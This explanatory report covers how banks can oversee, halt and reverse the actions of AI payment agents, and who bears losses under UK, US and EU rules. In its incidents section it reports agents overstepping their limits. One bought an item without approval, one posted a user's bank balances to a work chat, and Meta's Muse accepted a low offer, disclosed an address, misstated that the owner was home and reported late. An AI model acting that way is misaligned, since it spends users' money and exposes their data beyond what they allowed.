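The FCA found that firms using AI safely generally define what triggers escalation, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. Some other firms had introduced tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising a problem or challenging a decision, according to National Law Review. A useful trigger for a bank would be specific, such as "20 corrections in an hour are escalated to the duty manager, who can stop the agent". The FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit teams to have the authority to intervene.

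Under UK rules, regulators can hold named senior managers personally accountable for their part of a firm. These managers must understand the risks of AI well enough to challenge their staff and take reasonable steps to manage those risks, but the FCA doesn't expect them to be AI specialists. The regulators have declined to create a separate senior role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects the focus in many firms to fall on the head of operations, because that person normally oversees technology. In the FCA's examples of good practice, managers are instead responsible for the AI in their own business areas. A payment agent involves both technology and retail banking, so the bank should record which manager is accountable for the agent and who decides whether to restart it.

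Senior managers also need regular figures. *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026) reports that Charles Schwab's chief executive personally receives a weekly count of the outside agents the firm has detected and rejected. Weekly figures help show trends, but the staff who stop agents need figures by the minute or hour.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the October publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). He has a point, since a bank still has to choose its own response times and staffing. The FCA's 24 November guidance on agents is firmer in tone. The regulator expects firms to show that they understand the controls needed to manage risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action,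 FCA Warns Financial Firms*. A bank could meet part of that expectation by timing its staff's responses in a drill on a busy payday.

### Reporting failures and near misses

A near miss is an error caught before it does harm, such as an unapproved £50,000 transfer that a checkpoint refuses. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech on 19 October that the regulator's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Legal 500 quotes her as calling near-miss reporting for agents a "regulatory priority".

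UK banks must already tell the FCA without undue delay about major operational or security incidents that affect payments. Neither Legal 500 nor The Paypers gives a start date for the extension or a definition of "significant", so banks have to set their own threshold for now.

Near misses are valuable because they outnumber failures. If a checkpoint stops 99 of every 100 unapproved payments, the bank gets 99 warnings for each failure. But a large bank could block thousands of proposals a day, and reporting each one would overwhelm the regulator. A sensible reporting threshold would include any blocked action that could have cost a customer more than the bank's ceiling for a single error. It would also include smaller errors that no control caught and that were found only by luck, for example because a customer happened to check the app before a scheduled payment went out.

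### Known incidents

News searches covering June to early December 2026 found no reported case of a bank's own agent wrongly moving a customer's money or changing account settings. The October reports about outside agents in US accounts don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses either, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

The closest documented cases come from shopping and selling. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes Annica Benning, who asked an agent from the startup Instinct to suggest replacements for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice and bought a bikini, although she says she never approved it. Benning explained that the agent asks for approval of credit card purchases, but this one used store credit. A bank could make the same mistake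 if it required approval for card payments but not for transfers.

Mint also reports that an agent with read-only access to Shane Mac's bank accounts posted his balances to his company's work chat. No money moved, so a bank that monitored only payments would have missed the disclosure.

A bank that waited for its agent to report a mistake would often learn of it too late. In Toronto, Matt Robb let Meta's Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. It accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and confirmed that Robb was home when he was out. Robb learned of the failed sale only late that night, when Muse told him (TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*). He had granted an "always allow" permission but still expected Muse to ask before accepting offers, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. In another case, Muse proposed a price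 $100 below Robb's minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged.

The lack of reported banking cases is weak evidence that nothing very large has gone wrong, because a fault that misdirected thousands of payments would be hard to keep quiet. It is much weaker evidence that small errors are rare. A customer who finds £1,600 in savings instead of £350 may move the excess back and tell nobody, and a bank that corrects an error privately has little reason to publicise it. Agents that move money for bank customers are also only months old, and many still need approval for payments to other people. Even a complete list of errors wouldn't give an error rate without a count of the agents' actions.

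## Stopping and reversing a mistaken action

Suppose the customer who finds £1,600 in savings instead of £350 does call the bank. The agent had taken "keep £1,000 and save the rest" literally and left only £1,000 in the current account, with £1,250 of bills due the next day. Early the next morning the rent took £950, and the £300 direct debit for the customer's credit card then failed because only £50 remained. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

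The bank can fix this fairly easily because the money still belongs to the customer and hasn't left the bank. But staff can make the problem worse by taking sensible steps in the wrong order.

### The first hour

The customer calls at 9 a.m., a few hours after the card payment failed.

1. Suspend the mandate. If staff return the money first, a standing instruction to save everything above £1,000 could send it straight back to savings. A suspension has to block new actions as firmly as revocation does, but it lets the customer correct the mandate later instead of setting up a new one.
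2. Hold what is pending. An agent that overlooked the bills may have planned other payments on the same wrong balance, so staff look for uncommitted actions under all the customer's mandates. They read each one before holding it, because holding tomorrow's electricity payment could cause a second missed bill.
3. Preserve the records. Staff save the customer's words, the mandate, the balances and bills the agent read, its tool calls and the model version. Kurz and colleagues recommend keeping both the time an event took effect and the time the system recorded it. A confirmation that arrives after the suspension may belong to a payment the bank committed before it. With only one of the two times, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the suspended agent kept paying.
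4. Identify dependent actions. Staff list what has happened, or failed to happen, because of the error. Here the card payment failed, and anything else due today will probably fail too.
5. Choose the route back. This depends on where the money went and whether it is still there.
6. Tell the customer. A short first message should go out within minutes, even if staff are still working through the earlier steps, because a worried customer may start moving money at the same time as the bank.

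The bank should tell the customer more than "something went wrong". *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) proposes a summary of what the agent completed, what has been undone, what is still pending and what cannot be reversed. For this customer, the bank could write: "We moved £1,600 to your savings yesterday, but it should have been £350. Your rent went out. Your £300 card payment failed. We've paused the agent and can move £1,250 back now."

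Stopping an agent can cost the customer money. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and is then asked for the renter's full bank history and biometric ID. Security software correctly halts the application, but the renter loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated with the letting agency. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the customer should choose which loss to accept before the system halts, but they do not say what should happen if the customer is asleep. A sensible default is whichever option the customer can still change in the morning.

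### What each payment route allows

A bank can reverse a transfer on its own books by making an opposite entry. Once the money has reached another bank, the sending bank can often only request a recall, which may fail.

| Route | Who can undo the payment | Deadline | Whether the recipient must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between the customer's own accounts at one bank | The bank | None, as long as the money is there | No other party is involved |
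| UK Faster Payments | The recipient's bank, at the request of the customer's bank | Claims can go back 36 months, and take up to 20 working days | The recipient can dispute the claim |
| UK direct debit | The customer's bank, if there was an error in the payment | No fixed limit, but old claims need evidence | No |
| Card | The merchant by a refund, or the card issuer by a chargeback | Often 120 days for a chargeback | No, but the merchant can contest a chargeback |
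| US ACH | The sender or its bank, by a reversing entry | Five banking days after settlement | No, but the reversal fails if the money has gone |
| US RTP and FedNow | The recipient's bank, at the request of the sender's bank | None that gives the sender a right to the money | Normally yes |
| SEPA instant payment | The recipient's bank, at the request of the payer's bank | 10 banking days for duplicates and technical errors, 13 months for a wrong account or amount | Normally yes for a wrong account or amount |

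### Mistaken bank transfers in the UK

UK banks share a procedure for recovering mistaken payments, called credit payment recovery. Griffin, a UK bank that supplies accounts to other companies, describes it in *Credit payment recovery*. The procedure covers payments of £25 or more that a customer or bank sent in error through Faster Payments or Bacs, the UK's slower batch system. The recipient has 15 working days to dispute the claim, and the banks must finish within 20. In *I've paid the wrong account*, the building society Nationwide promises to contact the other bank within two working days, which leaves that bank 18 to respond.

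If the recipient doesn't object, their bank should return the money. A dispute is much harder to resolve. When the industry introduced its original code, banks couldn't take any money back without the recipient's consent if the facts weren't clear-cut, according to Finextra's *UK consumers to get redress for mobile and online payments*. The payer might then have to go to court.

Griffin's recovery process excludes suspected fraud, so if a false invoice misled the agent, the case belongs with the fraud team. It also excludes single payments under £25. If a faulty update caused an agent to send £20 to the wrong person for each of 1,000 customers, £20,000 would be misdirected and none of the payments would qualify for the process.

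If a customer gives the wrong account number, regulation 90 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 requires their bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but does not guarantee that it will succeed. The bank may charge for this if the contract allows. The recipient's bank must co-operate.

When Griffin makes a processing error, it refunds the customer the same day, and the customer keeps the refund even if Griffin fails to recover the money. A bank should consider doing the same when its agent picks the wrong payee. The next section covers whether it has to.

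### How often the money comes back

None of the schemes in the table appears to publish a recovery rate for mistaken payments. There is some UK survey evidence, all from companies with something to sell. FF News reports research by Monzo, an app-based bank, in which 32% of people who had sent a payment wrongly lost money as a result. loveMONEY's *Paid the wrong person or bank account?* cites an older survey by the payments firm VibePay, which found that 28% never got a mistaken transfer back.

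These figures suggest that about 70% of people recover their money. The earlier calculation of expected loss assumed only 40% for a payment to a new payee. At 70%, an error on a £500 payment would cost £170 instead of £320, including £20 of knock-on costs. Asking for approval would then be worthwhile if the agent gets more than about one payment in 1,000 wrong, compared with one in 1,900 before. However, the surveys measure how many people recovered their money, not how much money was recovered, and they probably include many payments to friends who were happy to return them.

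UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, reports that banks reimbursed 61% of losses in 2025 from scams in which criminals persuaded customers to send money. This figure measures compensation from the banks, so it doesn't show how much they recovered from the recipients.

### A chance to stop the payment first

Stopping a payment before it leaves the account works much better than recovering it afterwards. As Monzo's *You can now undo payments* explains, the bank holds a transfer for 15 seconds by default after the customer confirms it, and the customer can press "undo" during that time to stop it. The customer can change the delay to 10, 30 or 60 seconds, or turn it off.

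FStech's *Monzo’s Undo Payments tool has prevented £323m of accidental payments* (2026) reports that customers stopped 1.6 million payments in less than a year, averaging about £202 each. They typically took nine seconds to stop a payment. Some had probably changed their minds, but the figures show that people often notice a mistake almost immediately.

A customer can catch a mistaken payment within a 15-second hold only if they are looking at the screen. If an agent pays a bill at 3 a.m., the hold ends while the customer is asleep. Payments that an agent starts without the customer present should therefore have a longer hold, beginning when the bank sends the notification. An hour's delay would usually do little harm, because nobody is waiting at a till for these payments. If a payment has a cut-off, the agent needs to start it early enough to allow for the hold.

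### Direct debits and cards

Direct Debit, the UK scheme through which companies collect bills, guarantees customers a full and immediate refund from their bank if the bank or the company makes an error in the payment. The scheme's rules require the bank to make this refund, according to Bacs' *Indemnity claims*. The bank may ask for details of the error first. According to GoCardless, claims have no time limit and the bank reclaims the money from the company. Customers have to repay refunds they weren't entitled to.

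Refunds are less certain for old claims. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5482884*, an ombudsman decided that Santander didn't have to refund payments immediately and without question when the customer hadn't challenged them for several years. The customer also hadn't provided reasonable evidence of an error.

The guarantee is poorly suited to many agent errors. If an agent signs a customer up to the wrong gym and the gym collects exactly the amount on the form, the customer would probably have to ask the gym for a refund, because the guarantee excludes contractual disputes with the company. GoCardless' *The Direct Debit Guarantee in Plain English* confirms that customers can still prevent the next collection by cancelling at any time before the payment is due.

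Card payments have a similar gap. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes the payment back from the merchant's bank under the card network's rules. This works for fraud, duplicate charges, wrong amounts or goods that never arrived. It generally doesn't work if the agent ordered the wrong thing and the merchant delivered it as ordered.

The customer then needs a refund from the merchant. UK and EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days of delivery, but this right doesn't cover leisure events on a fixed date. If the agent had bought the ING cardholder in the Netherlands concert tickets for the wrong night, the cardholder couldn't have used this right to cancel them.

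### Routes in the US and the EU

ACH, the US network that carries most salaries and many bill payments, processes payments in batches, which leaves some room for correction. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, allows a reversing entry within five banking days of settlement for errors such as a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient or a wrong amount, but not for a change of mind. The recipient doesn't have to consent, but their bank can return the reversal unpaid if the account is empty.

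Payments on the two US instant payment systems, RTP and FedNow, are final. The sender's bank can formally request the money back, but the recipient's bank can refuse. An agent that pays a bill a week early by ACH therefore gives the bank a better chance of fixing a mistake than one that pays at the last minute by FedNow.

The rules for instant payments in euros set different deadlines for different types of error. A bank that sends a payment twice has 10 banking days to recall the duplicate. If the account or amount was wrong, the payer has up to 13 months to ask for the money back, and the recipient's bank must answer within 15 banking days. The recipient can normally refuse, and a later request gives them more time to spend the money.

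### Recovering the £1,600

The correct transfer was £350, so the bank should return £1,250. Returning the full £1,600 would also reverse the £350 the customer wanted to save.

Many UK banks try a failed direct debit again on the same afternoon. If the money comes back in time, the account recovers completely:

| Event | Current account | Moved to savings |
|---|---|---|
| After the mistaken transfer | £1,000 | £1,600 |
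| Rent of £950 leaves | £50 | £1,600 |
| Card bill of £300 fails | £50 | £1,600 |
| Bank returns £1,250 | £1,300 | £350 |
| Card bill succeeds on the second try | £1,000 | £350 |

The result is exactly what the customer asked for. It would have been different if the agent had sent the £1,600 to another bank:

| Where the money went | How £1,250 comes back | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-access savings at the same bank | The bank reverses part of the transfer | Seconds |
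| The customer's instant-access savings at another bank | The customer logs in there and sends it back | Minutes to a day |
| The customer's notice account at another bank | The customer gives notice or pays a penalty | Weeks or months |
| A stranger's account | The two banks use credit payment recovery | Up to 20 working days, if at all |

In the second case, the customer can retrieve the money even though their bank can't. Formal recovery would be a mistake because it takes weeks, and the customer may be able to move the money back within hours. Staff should find out who owns the receiving account before opening a claim.

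If the money can't return by the afternoon, the bank can lend the customer £250 without interest, which, with the £50 in the account, covers the card bill. This remedies the mistake without reversing it, and probably costs everyone less than dealing with a missed payment.

If the second attempt to collect the payment also fails, the direct debit guarantee doesn't help, because the card company took nothing. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Direct debits* mentions complaints from customers who lost out because a payment wasn't made. The card company may charge a late fee and report the missed payment to credit agencies, so someone has to ask it to reverse both. A bank transfer can take until the end of the next business day to reach the card account. *Pay.UKs work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025), from the operator of Faster Payments, lists credit cards among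 the accounts that banks may be unable to credit in near real time.

The mistake in the first case was easy to undo. Bhatia and Neuman argue that when this is true of an agent's errors, developers may let it guess more often. They haven't measured this effect, and they acknowledge that researchers still dispute a similar claim that seat belts encourage careless driving. They propose permanently counting every reversed action against the agent. A bank should do this too, and include the £1,600 transfer in the agent's error rate even if the customer had all the money back by lunchtime.

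### Undoing several steps

An agent often takes several actions to complete one request. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a builder a £3,000 deposit, and the agent misreads the account number on the invoice. With the necessary approvals, it has:

1. raised the payment limit from £500 to £5,000
2. saved the builder as a payee
3. moved £3,000 from savings to the current account
4. paid the £3,000

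Under the saga pattern, software normally runs the compensating actions for these steps in reverse order. The bank first tries to recall the payment. When the £3,000 returns, the bank moves it back to savings, then deletes the wrong payee and lowers the limit. Moving £3,000 to savings before the payment returned could empty the current account and cause other bills to fail.

Undoing steps in strict reverse order isn't always best, though. Nothing depends on the higher limit once the payment has gone, and leaving it in place for weeks during a recall exposes the customer to more losses. The bank should restore the original limit immediately, and delete the payee after saving the account details for the recall. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that follows a better rule, which is not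 to undo a step while a later step that depends on it is still in effect or pending.

A compensating action is a new action, so it too can fail or leave the bank unsure what happened. If the recall fails, the bank has to repair what it can. It can help the customer pay the real builder, explain the delay to the builder so that the date stays free, and consider who bears the £3,000 loss.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built this kind of undoing into software outside the agent. The software logs every tool call. If a step fails, it retries the step, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, it undoes the completed steps in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the software succeeded in two of three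 runs, while the same agent without it failed all three. With GPT-5.4, a model with stronger reasoning, the software also failed all three.

Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, but the design has two weaknesses that a bank can avoid. In these runs, a language model had to work out which tool undoes which. Developers can instead write the pairs in advance, and a bank should always do so. The software also treats any tool with no known undo as having no lasting effects. This is wrong for a bank, because an instant payment has a lasting effect and no reliable undo, so any action without a paired undo should go to a person.

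The bank also needs to limit the number of corrections. Perera and colleagues compared their software with a version of SagaLLM they had modified, in which a language model plans the recovery. When they removed the modified version's limits in one test, it got stuck replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions.

### Restoring settings

Restoring an old setting is easy if the bank has stored the previous value. The effects of the wrong setting may last longer.

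| Mistaken change | What the bank can restore | What may not come back |
|---|---|---|
| New postal address | The old address | Statements or a replacement card already sent to a stranger |
| New phone number | The old number | Security codes already sent, and anything someone did with them |
| Higher payment limit | The old limit | Payments made under the higher one |
| Cancelled card | Nothing, usually, so the bank issues a new card | Several days without a card, and subscriptions that fail on the old number |
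| Closed account | Sometimes the same account, otherwise a new one | The old account number, and payments that other banks have returned |
| Deposit in a cash ISA | The money | The tax allowance the deposit used |

The last row can apply to the £1,600 transfer. A cash ISA is a UK savings account that pays tax-free interest, and a saver can currently put up to £20,000 a year into ISAs. Suppose the customer has £1,600 of allowance left and the agent puts all of it into an ISA. If the bank then returns £1,250, the customer may have no allowance left until April. Only some providers offer "flexible" ISAs, which let savers replace withdrawals in the same tax year without using more allowance, so staff need to check whether the ISA is flexible before taking the money out. If it isn't, the customer might prefer to leave the money there and borrow £250 from the bank for a few days.

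When a bank restores a phone number, it also has to end any open sessions, cancel unused codes and check every payee, limit and payment added while the wrong number was in place. Correcting the number won't lock out a criminal who has already registered a new device.

Before undoing a change, the bank also has to check that the wrong value is still there. Suppose an agent enters a wrong address on Monday, and the customer phones on Wednesday to replace it with the address of a new home. On Friday, staff undo all the agent's changes from that week. If the software simply restores the address from before Monday, the next bank card goes to the customer's previous home. The software should restore an old value only if the current one is still the value the agent wrote, and otherwise prompt staff to decide.

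Tallam raises a similar problem for systems with several agents. If the agents' actions overlap, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. A bank that reverses a faulty update across thousands of accounts should expect that customers, staff or other agents have changed some of those accounts since the update.

### Why a correction needs a fresh check

Letting the agent correct its own mistake is risky, because the agent that overlooked the bills may also misjudge how much to return. It also no longer has authority to act, because the bank has suspended its mandate.

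Researchers disagree about where the authority for a correction should come from. Tallam treats permission for an action as permission to undo it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, requires separate authorisation for any compensating action. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to attach the remedy to the original permission, so that an agent that delegates the permission to another agent also passes on the remedy.

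The savings mandate could state in advance that the bank may return a mistaken transfer to the current account, so that staff don't have to wait for a customer who is on a plane. The bank's checkpoint should still treat each return as a new action and check it against current records. There is little research to draw on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. None measured how well agents undo outside effects after their authority has lapsed, which is the bank's situation here.

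The evidence on how agents cope with failures is discouraging. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task once normally and once in a version where the reply to a completed action was lost.

The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered from a lost reply in only 46.7% of runs. Simply repeating the call duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The main study used small, older models, but commercial models showed the same gap.

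Stronger models do better but don't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues, who built RetryBench, report that in Li's tests with requests still in transit, GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%. These experiments show that an agent can do a task well and still be poor at cleaning up after it. However, they cover interrupted tasks rather than wrong decisions, so they don't measure how often an agent would make a mistake in returning £1,250.

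Ordinary software can help by checking the real state first. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this significantly reduced duplicates in every setting it tested. Zhu and colleagues went further and had planning software recommend the agent's next step. Agents safely completed 30 of 58 interrupted tasks with this advice and 9 of 58 with only the evidence. However, the planning software had complete information in advance about how the simulated services could fail, which a bank will never have.

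For the savings transfer, a fresh check before the bank returns any money would cover the following:

- The £1,600 transfer really happened, and the money is still in savings.
- Nobody has returned any of it already.
- £1,250 is still the right amount, given today's balance and bills.
- Taking the money out won't trigger a penalty or waste a tax allowance.
- The correction has its own permanent request number, linked to the original transfer.

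Without the second check, the bank can easily cause a new error. Suppose the savings account held £5,000 before the mistaken transfer and £6,600 after it. At 9.05 a.m. the customer moves £1,250 back in the app, which leaves the correct £5,350. At 9.10 the bank's software returns another £1,250. Savings fall to £4,100, which removes the £350 the customer meant to save and £900 of older savings. The bank can prevent this by capping the total correction at £1,250 and counting the customer's own transfer towards that cap.

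The card bill carries a similar risk. If staff pay the £300 by bank transfer and the card company presents its direct debit again a few days later, the customer pays £600 and could have too little left for the next bill. Before sending the transfer, staff should ask the card company whether it plans to collect again. If it does, they should not send the transfer, but make sure the money is in the account on the day of collection.

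## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

If the bank can't recover the £3,000 that the agent sent to a stranger instead of the builder, somebody has to bear the loss. That could be the customer, the bank, or the company that made the agent. The answer usually depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, and lawmakers wrote the rules on authorisation with people in mind, not software. (The payments in this section's examples are illustrative.)

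### UK rules on consent and refunds

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer authorises a payment by consenting, in the form agreed with the bank, either to that payment or to a series of payments that includes it. A mandate can therefore authorise payments that an agent makes months later, but the regulations don't specify how precisely the mandate must describe those payments. Its wording could range from "tradespeople, up to £200 each time", which describes a series fairly well, to "whatever seems sensible", which describes almost nothing.

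A customer can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time. Later payments are then unauthorised, except for orders that can no longer be cancelled. If a bank's checkpoint misses the withdrawal of consent, the bank will normally have to refund whatever the agent pays afterwards.

Regulation 76 requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after learning of the payment. The bank must also restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment. The deadline applies unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities.

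If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected the payment. The last point could be hard to prove if the bank's own agent misread an invoice. Under Regulation 75, a record of someone using the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent, so the bank needs the outcome record as well.

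Regulation 77 lets the bank make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misuses a lost, stolen or misappropriated "payment instrument", a term that covers cards and login procedures. The customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they intentionally or through gross negligence failed to protect their login details. Gross negligence means something far worse than ordinary carelessness. But a customer who hasn't acted fraudulently pays nothing for misuse that happens after they report the problem, or if the bank failed to apply strong authentication where the law requires it. Such a customer also pays nothing for misuse in most online purchases, even if they were grossly negligent.

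A bank's systems can also execute an authorised payment incorrectly, for example by sending £1,800 when the customer ordered £180. Regulation 91, which Better Regulation reproduces, makes the bank liable for executing the order correctly. The bank must refund a defective payment without undue delay and restore the account. This doesn't apply if the customer supplied the wrong account number.

### What the Consumer Duty adds

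The payment regulations concern consent and execution, so they offer little help to a customer who gets the payment they requested and is harmed by it. The FCA's Consumer Duty is broader and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers' financial objectives. A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must remedy it, including with redress where appropriate.

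Customers can't sue a bank for breaching the Duty, but the Financial Ombudsman Service can take the Duty into account when deciding a complaint. Mills considers the Duty sound but wants the FCA to clarify how it applies when software makes more of the decisions. For now, a bank must decide for itself how much harm its agent should foresee.

Which? (2026) points to the Consumer Rights Act 2015 as another source of protection. The Act requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill. If the agent is part of the bank's service, a customer could argue that a careless choice of payee breaks the contract, even if the payment was authorised.

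### US rules

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from US consumer accounts. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

A US consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers depends on how quickly they report the problem. They lose at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss, and at most $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, there is no cap on their losses from transfers made after those 60 days. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so US consumers are better protected than UK ones in that respect. The bank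 has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

The definition has an exception that is very important for agents. A transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. An access device is a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to start transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, includes debit cards and PINs among its examples.

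Suppose a customer gives an outside agent their bank password to pay a $180 bill, and on Monday the agent pays $1,800. On Tuesday the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers, but on Wednesday the agent sends another $500. The customer bears the $1,620 overpaid on Monday. Wednesday's $500 is unauthorised, so the bank bears it, except for any amount the customer owes within the liability caps.

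Regulation E also requires banks to correct errors, including incorrect transfers and their own bookkeeping mistakes. A customer whose transfer doesn't count as unauthorised can sometimes get the money back this way.

### EU rules

Current EU law closely resembles the UK rules because the UK's regulations implemented an EU directive before Brexit. Banks must refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, and customers usually bear at most €50 of the loss.

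The new Payment Services Regulation, which still awaits the European Parliament's final vote, will apply directly in every member state. The agreed text gives customers a refund if a criminal posing as their bank tricks them into paying, provided they report it to the police and the bank. A customer who paid a fake invoice from a plumber wouldn't qualify, so the refund right will cover only some of the frauds that could deceive an agent.

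### Five cases

The table gives the most likely results for payments from a current or checking account. They are predictions from the rules, since the sources cite no court or ombudsman decision on a payment by a bank's agent.

| Case | Who probably pays in the UK | Who probably pays in the US | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own agent exceeds the mandate | The bank, under regulation 76 | The bank, under the rules on errors | Which US rule applies |
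| The bank's own agent misreads a vague request | The bank, unless the customer approved the payment | The same, but less certain | Whether the customer's words or the agent's form is the payment order |
| The bank's own agent obeys the words and causes harm | The bank, if it could have foreseen the harm | The customer | How much the bank should have foreseen |
| An outside agent exceeds its mandate | The bank first, then the payment initiation provider; disputed if the agent used a password | The customer, until they notify the bank | Whether a token counts as an access device |
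| A fraudster deceives an outside agent | The banks, if the scam rules apply; otherwise the customer | The customer | Whether deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the customer |

### The bank's own agent exceeds the mandate

Suppose the mandate allows payments of up to £200 to tradespeople. The agent reads a plumber's £180 invoice as £1,800, and a faulty checkpoint lets the payment through. The customer consented to a series of payments of £200 or less, so this one is unauthorised. Regulation 76 covers the whole £1,800, not just the excess. Since the customer still owes the plumber £180, it makes sense to leave that amount with the plumber and refund the customer £1,620.

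The bank can't deduct £35, because nobody lost or stole anything. Regulation 77 also rules out the deduction if a contractor working for the bank caused the loss.

A bank might argue that the agent acted by itself. Air Canada tried a similar argument before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly told him that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Another page on the website gave the correct policy.

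Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to compensate Moffatt. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

The decision doesn't bind courts in the UK or the US, and it concerned incorrect information rather than a payment. But its reasoning applies at least as strongly to a bank's agent that moves money, since the customer may have no chance to check anything before the agent acts. UK law supports the same conclusion. Mills cites the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, as confirming that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue them.

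In law, a person who appoints a human agent (the "principal") is normally responsible for what the agent does within their remit, and the agent is responsible for anything beyond it. In a July speech reported in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey questioned whether this rule works for software. He suggested that AI may be more like a tool, which would leave the principal liable for everything it does.

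That idea could hurt customers if applied carelessly, because a bank might describe the customer as the principal and the agent as the customer's tool. But the bank chose the model, built the checks and set the maximum limits, so it would be odd to hold the customer responsible when a checkpoint that only the bank could repair fails.

In the US, the bank probably bears the loss when its own software overpays. The overpayment should count as an incorrect transfer under the error rules, and the Act makes a bank liable for damage it causes by failing to make a properly instructed transfer in the correct amount. The caps on customers' liability for unauthorised transfers probably don't apply, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers started by the bank or its employees.

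### The bank's own agent misreads a vague request

A customer with two plumbers saved as payees tells the agent, "Pay the plumber £180," and the agent pays the wrong one. The payment is within the mandate's limits. Whether the bank must refund it depends on what counts as the customer's order.

The bank executed the order correctly if the order is the form that the agent filled in, but defectively if the order is what the customer said, because the money went to the wrong person. The customer has the better argument when the agent acted alone. The customer gave a description, and the bank's software turned it into an account number, so the bank can't easily claim that the customer supplied the wrong number.

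The bank's position is much stronger if the screen showed "Pay £180 to Dave Hill Plumbing" and the customer tapped "approve", because the customer consented to that payment and the bank carried it out. The customer could still complain that the agent chose carelessly or that the screen was unclear, but would have to rely on the Consumer Duty or the duty of reasonable care. The bank could argue that the customer should have noticed the mistake, but its case would be weaker if the two plumbers had similar names and the screen didn't show when the customer had last paid each one.

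The law therefore doesn't clearly require a bank to refund every payment that its agent sends to the wrong payee. The bank would still be sensible to refund the customer and then recover the money from the recipient, because arguing about a £180 payment could easily cost more than £180. US customers could make a similar argument under the error rules, but it would have the same weakness if they had approved the payment.

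### The bank's own agent obeys the words and causes harm

The agent took "keep £1,000 and save the rest" literally, so it moved £1,600 and left too little for the next day's bills. The customer authorised the transfer and the bank executed it correctly, so the customer has no claim under regulation 76 or regulation 91. The loss is whatever the transfer caused, such as the card company's late fee.

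The Consumer Duty is the customer's best argument. The bank could see that a £300 direct debit was due the next day, so the harm was foreseeable, and the agent could have prevented it by asking one question. The bank should probably pay the fee. If the agent couldn't see the missed bill, for example because the customer pays it from another bank, the customer would probably bear the cost.

Between these extremes, a bank might see that the customer has paid £700 to the same person on the first of every month for a year. A competent human assistant would probably ask about the payment, even though it isn't a registered bill. A bank that advertises its agent as able to understand a customer's finances will struggle to argue that the agent shouldn't have been expected to notice the pattern.

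US customers have less protection. Regulation E generally doesn't cover transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank if the customer has agreed that the bank will make them without a specific request each time. A standing instruction to save whatever is left each month would probably fall under this exception. The customer would then have to rely on the contract or on the general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which regulators enforce.

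Ashfords considers cases like this the hardest because the agent stays within a broad permission but produces a result the user didn't reasonably expect. Few users would trust agents if they had to bear every technically permitted loss, but useful services could become uneconomic if providers had to pay for every surprise. Ashfords says the allocation of loss should reflect the quality of the permissions and safeguards and how each party behaved.

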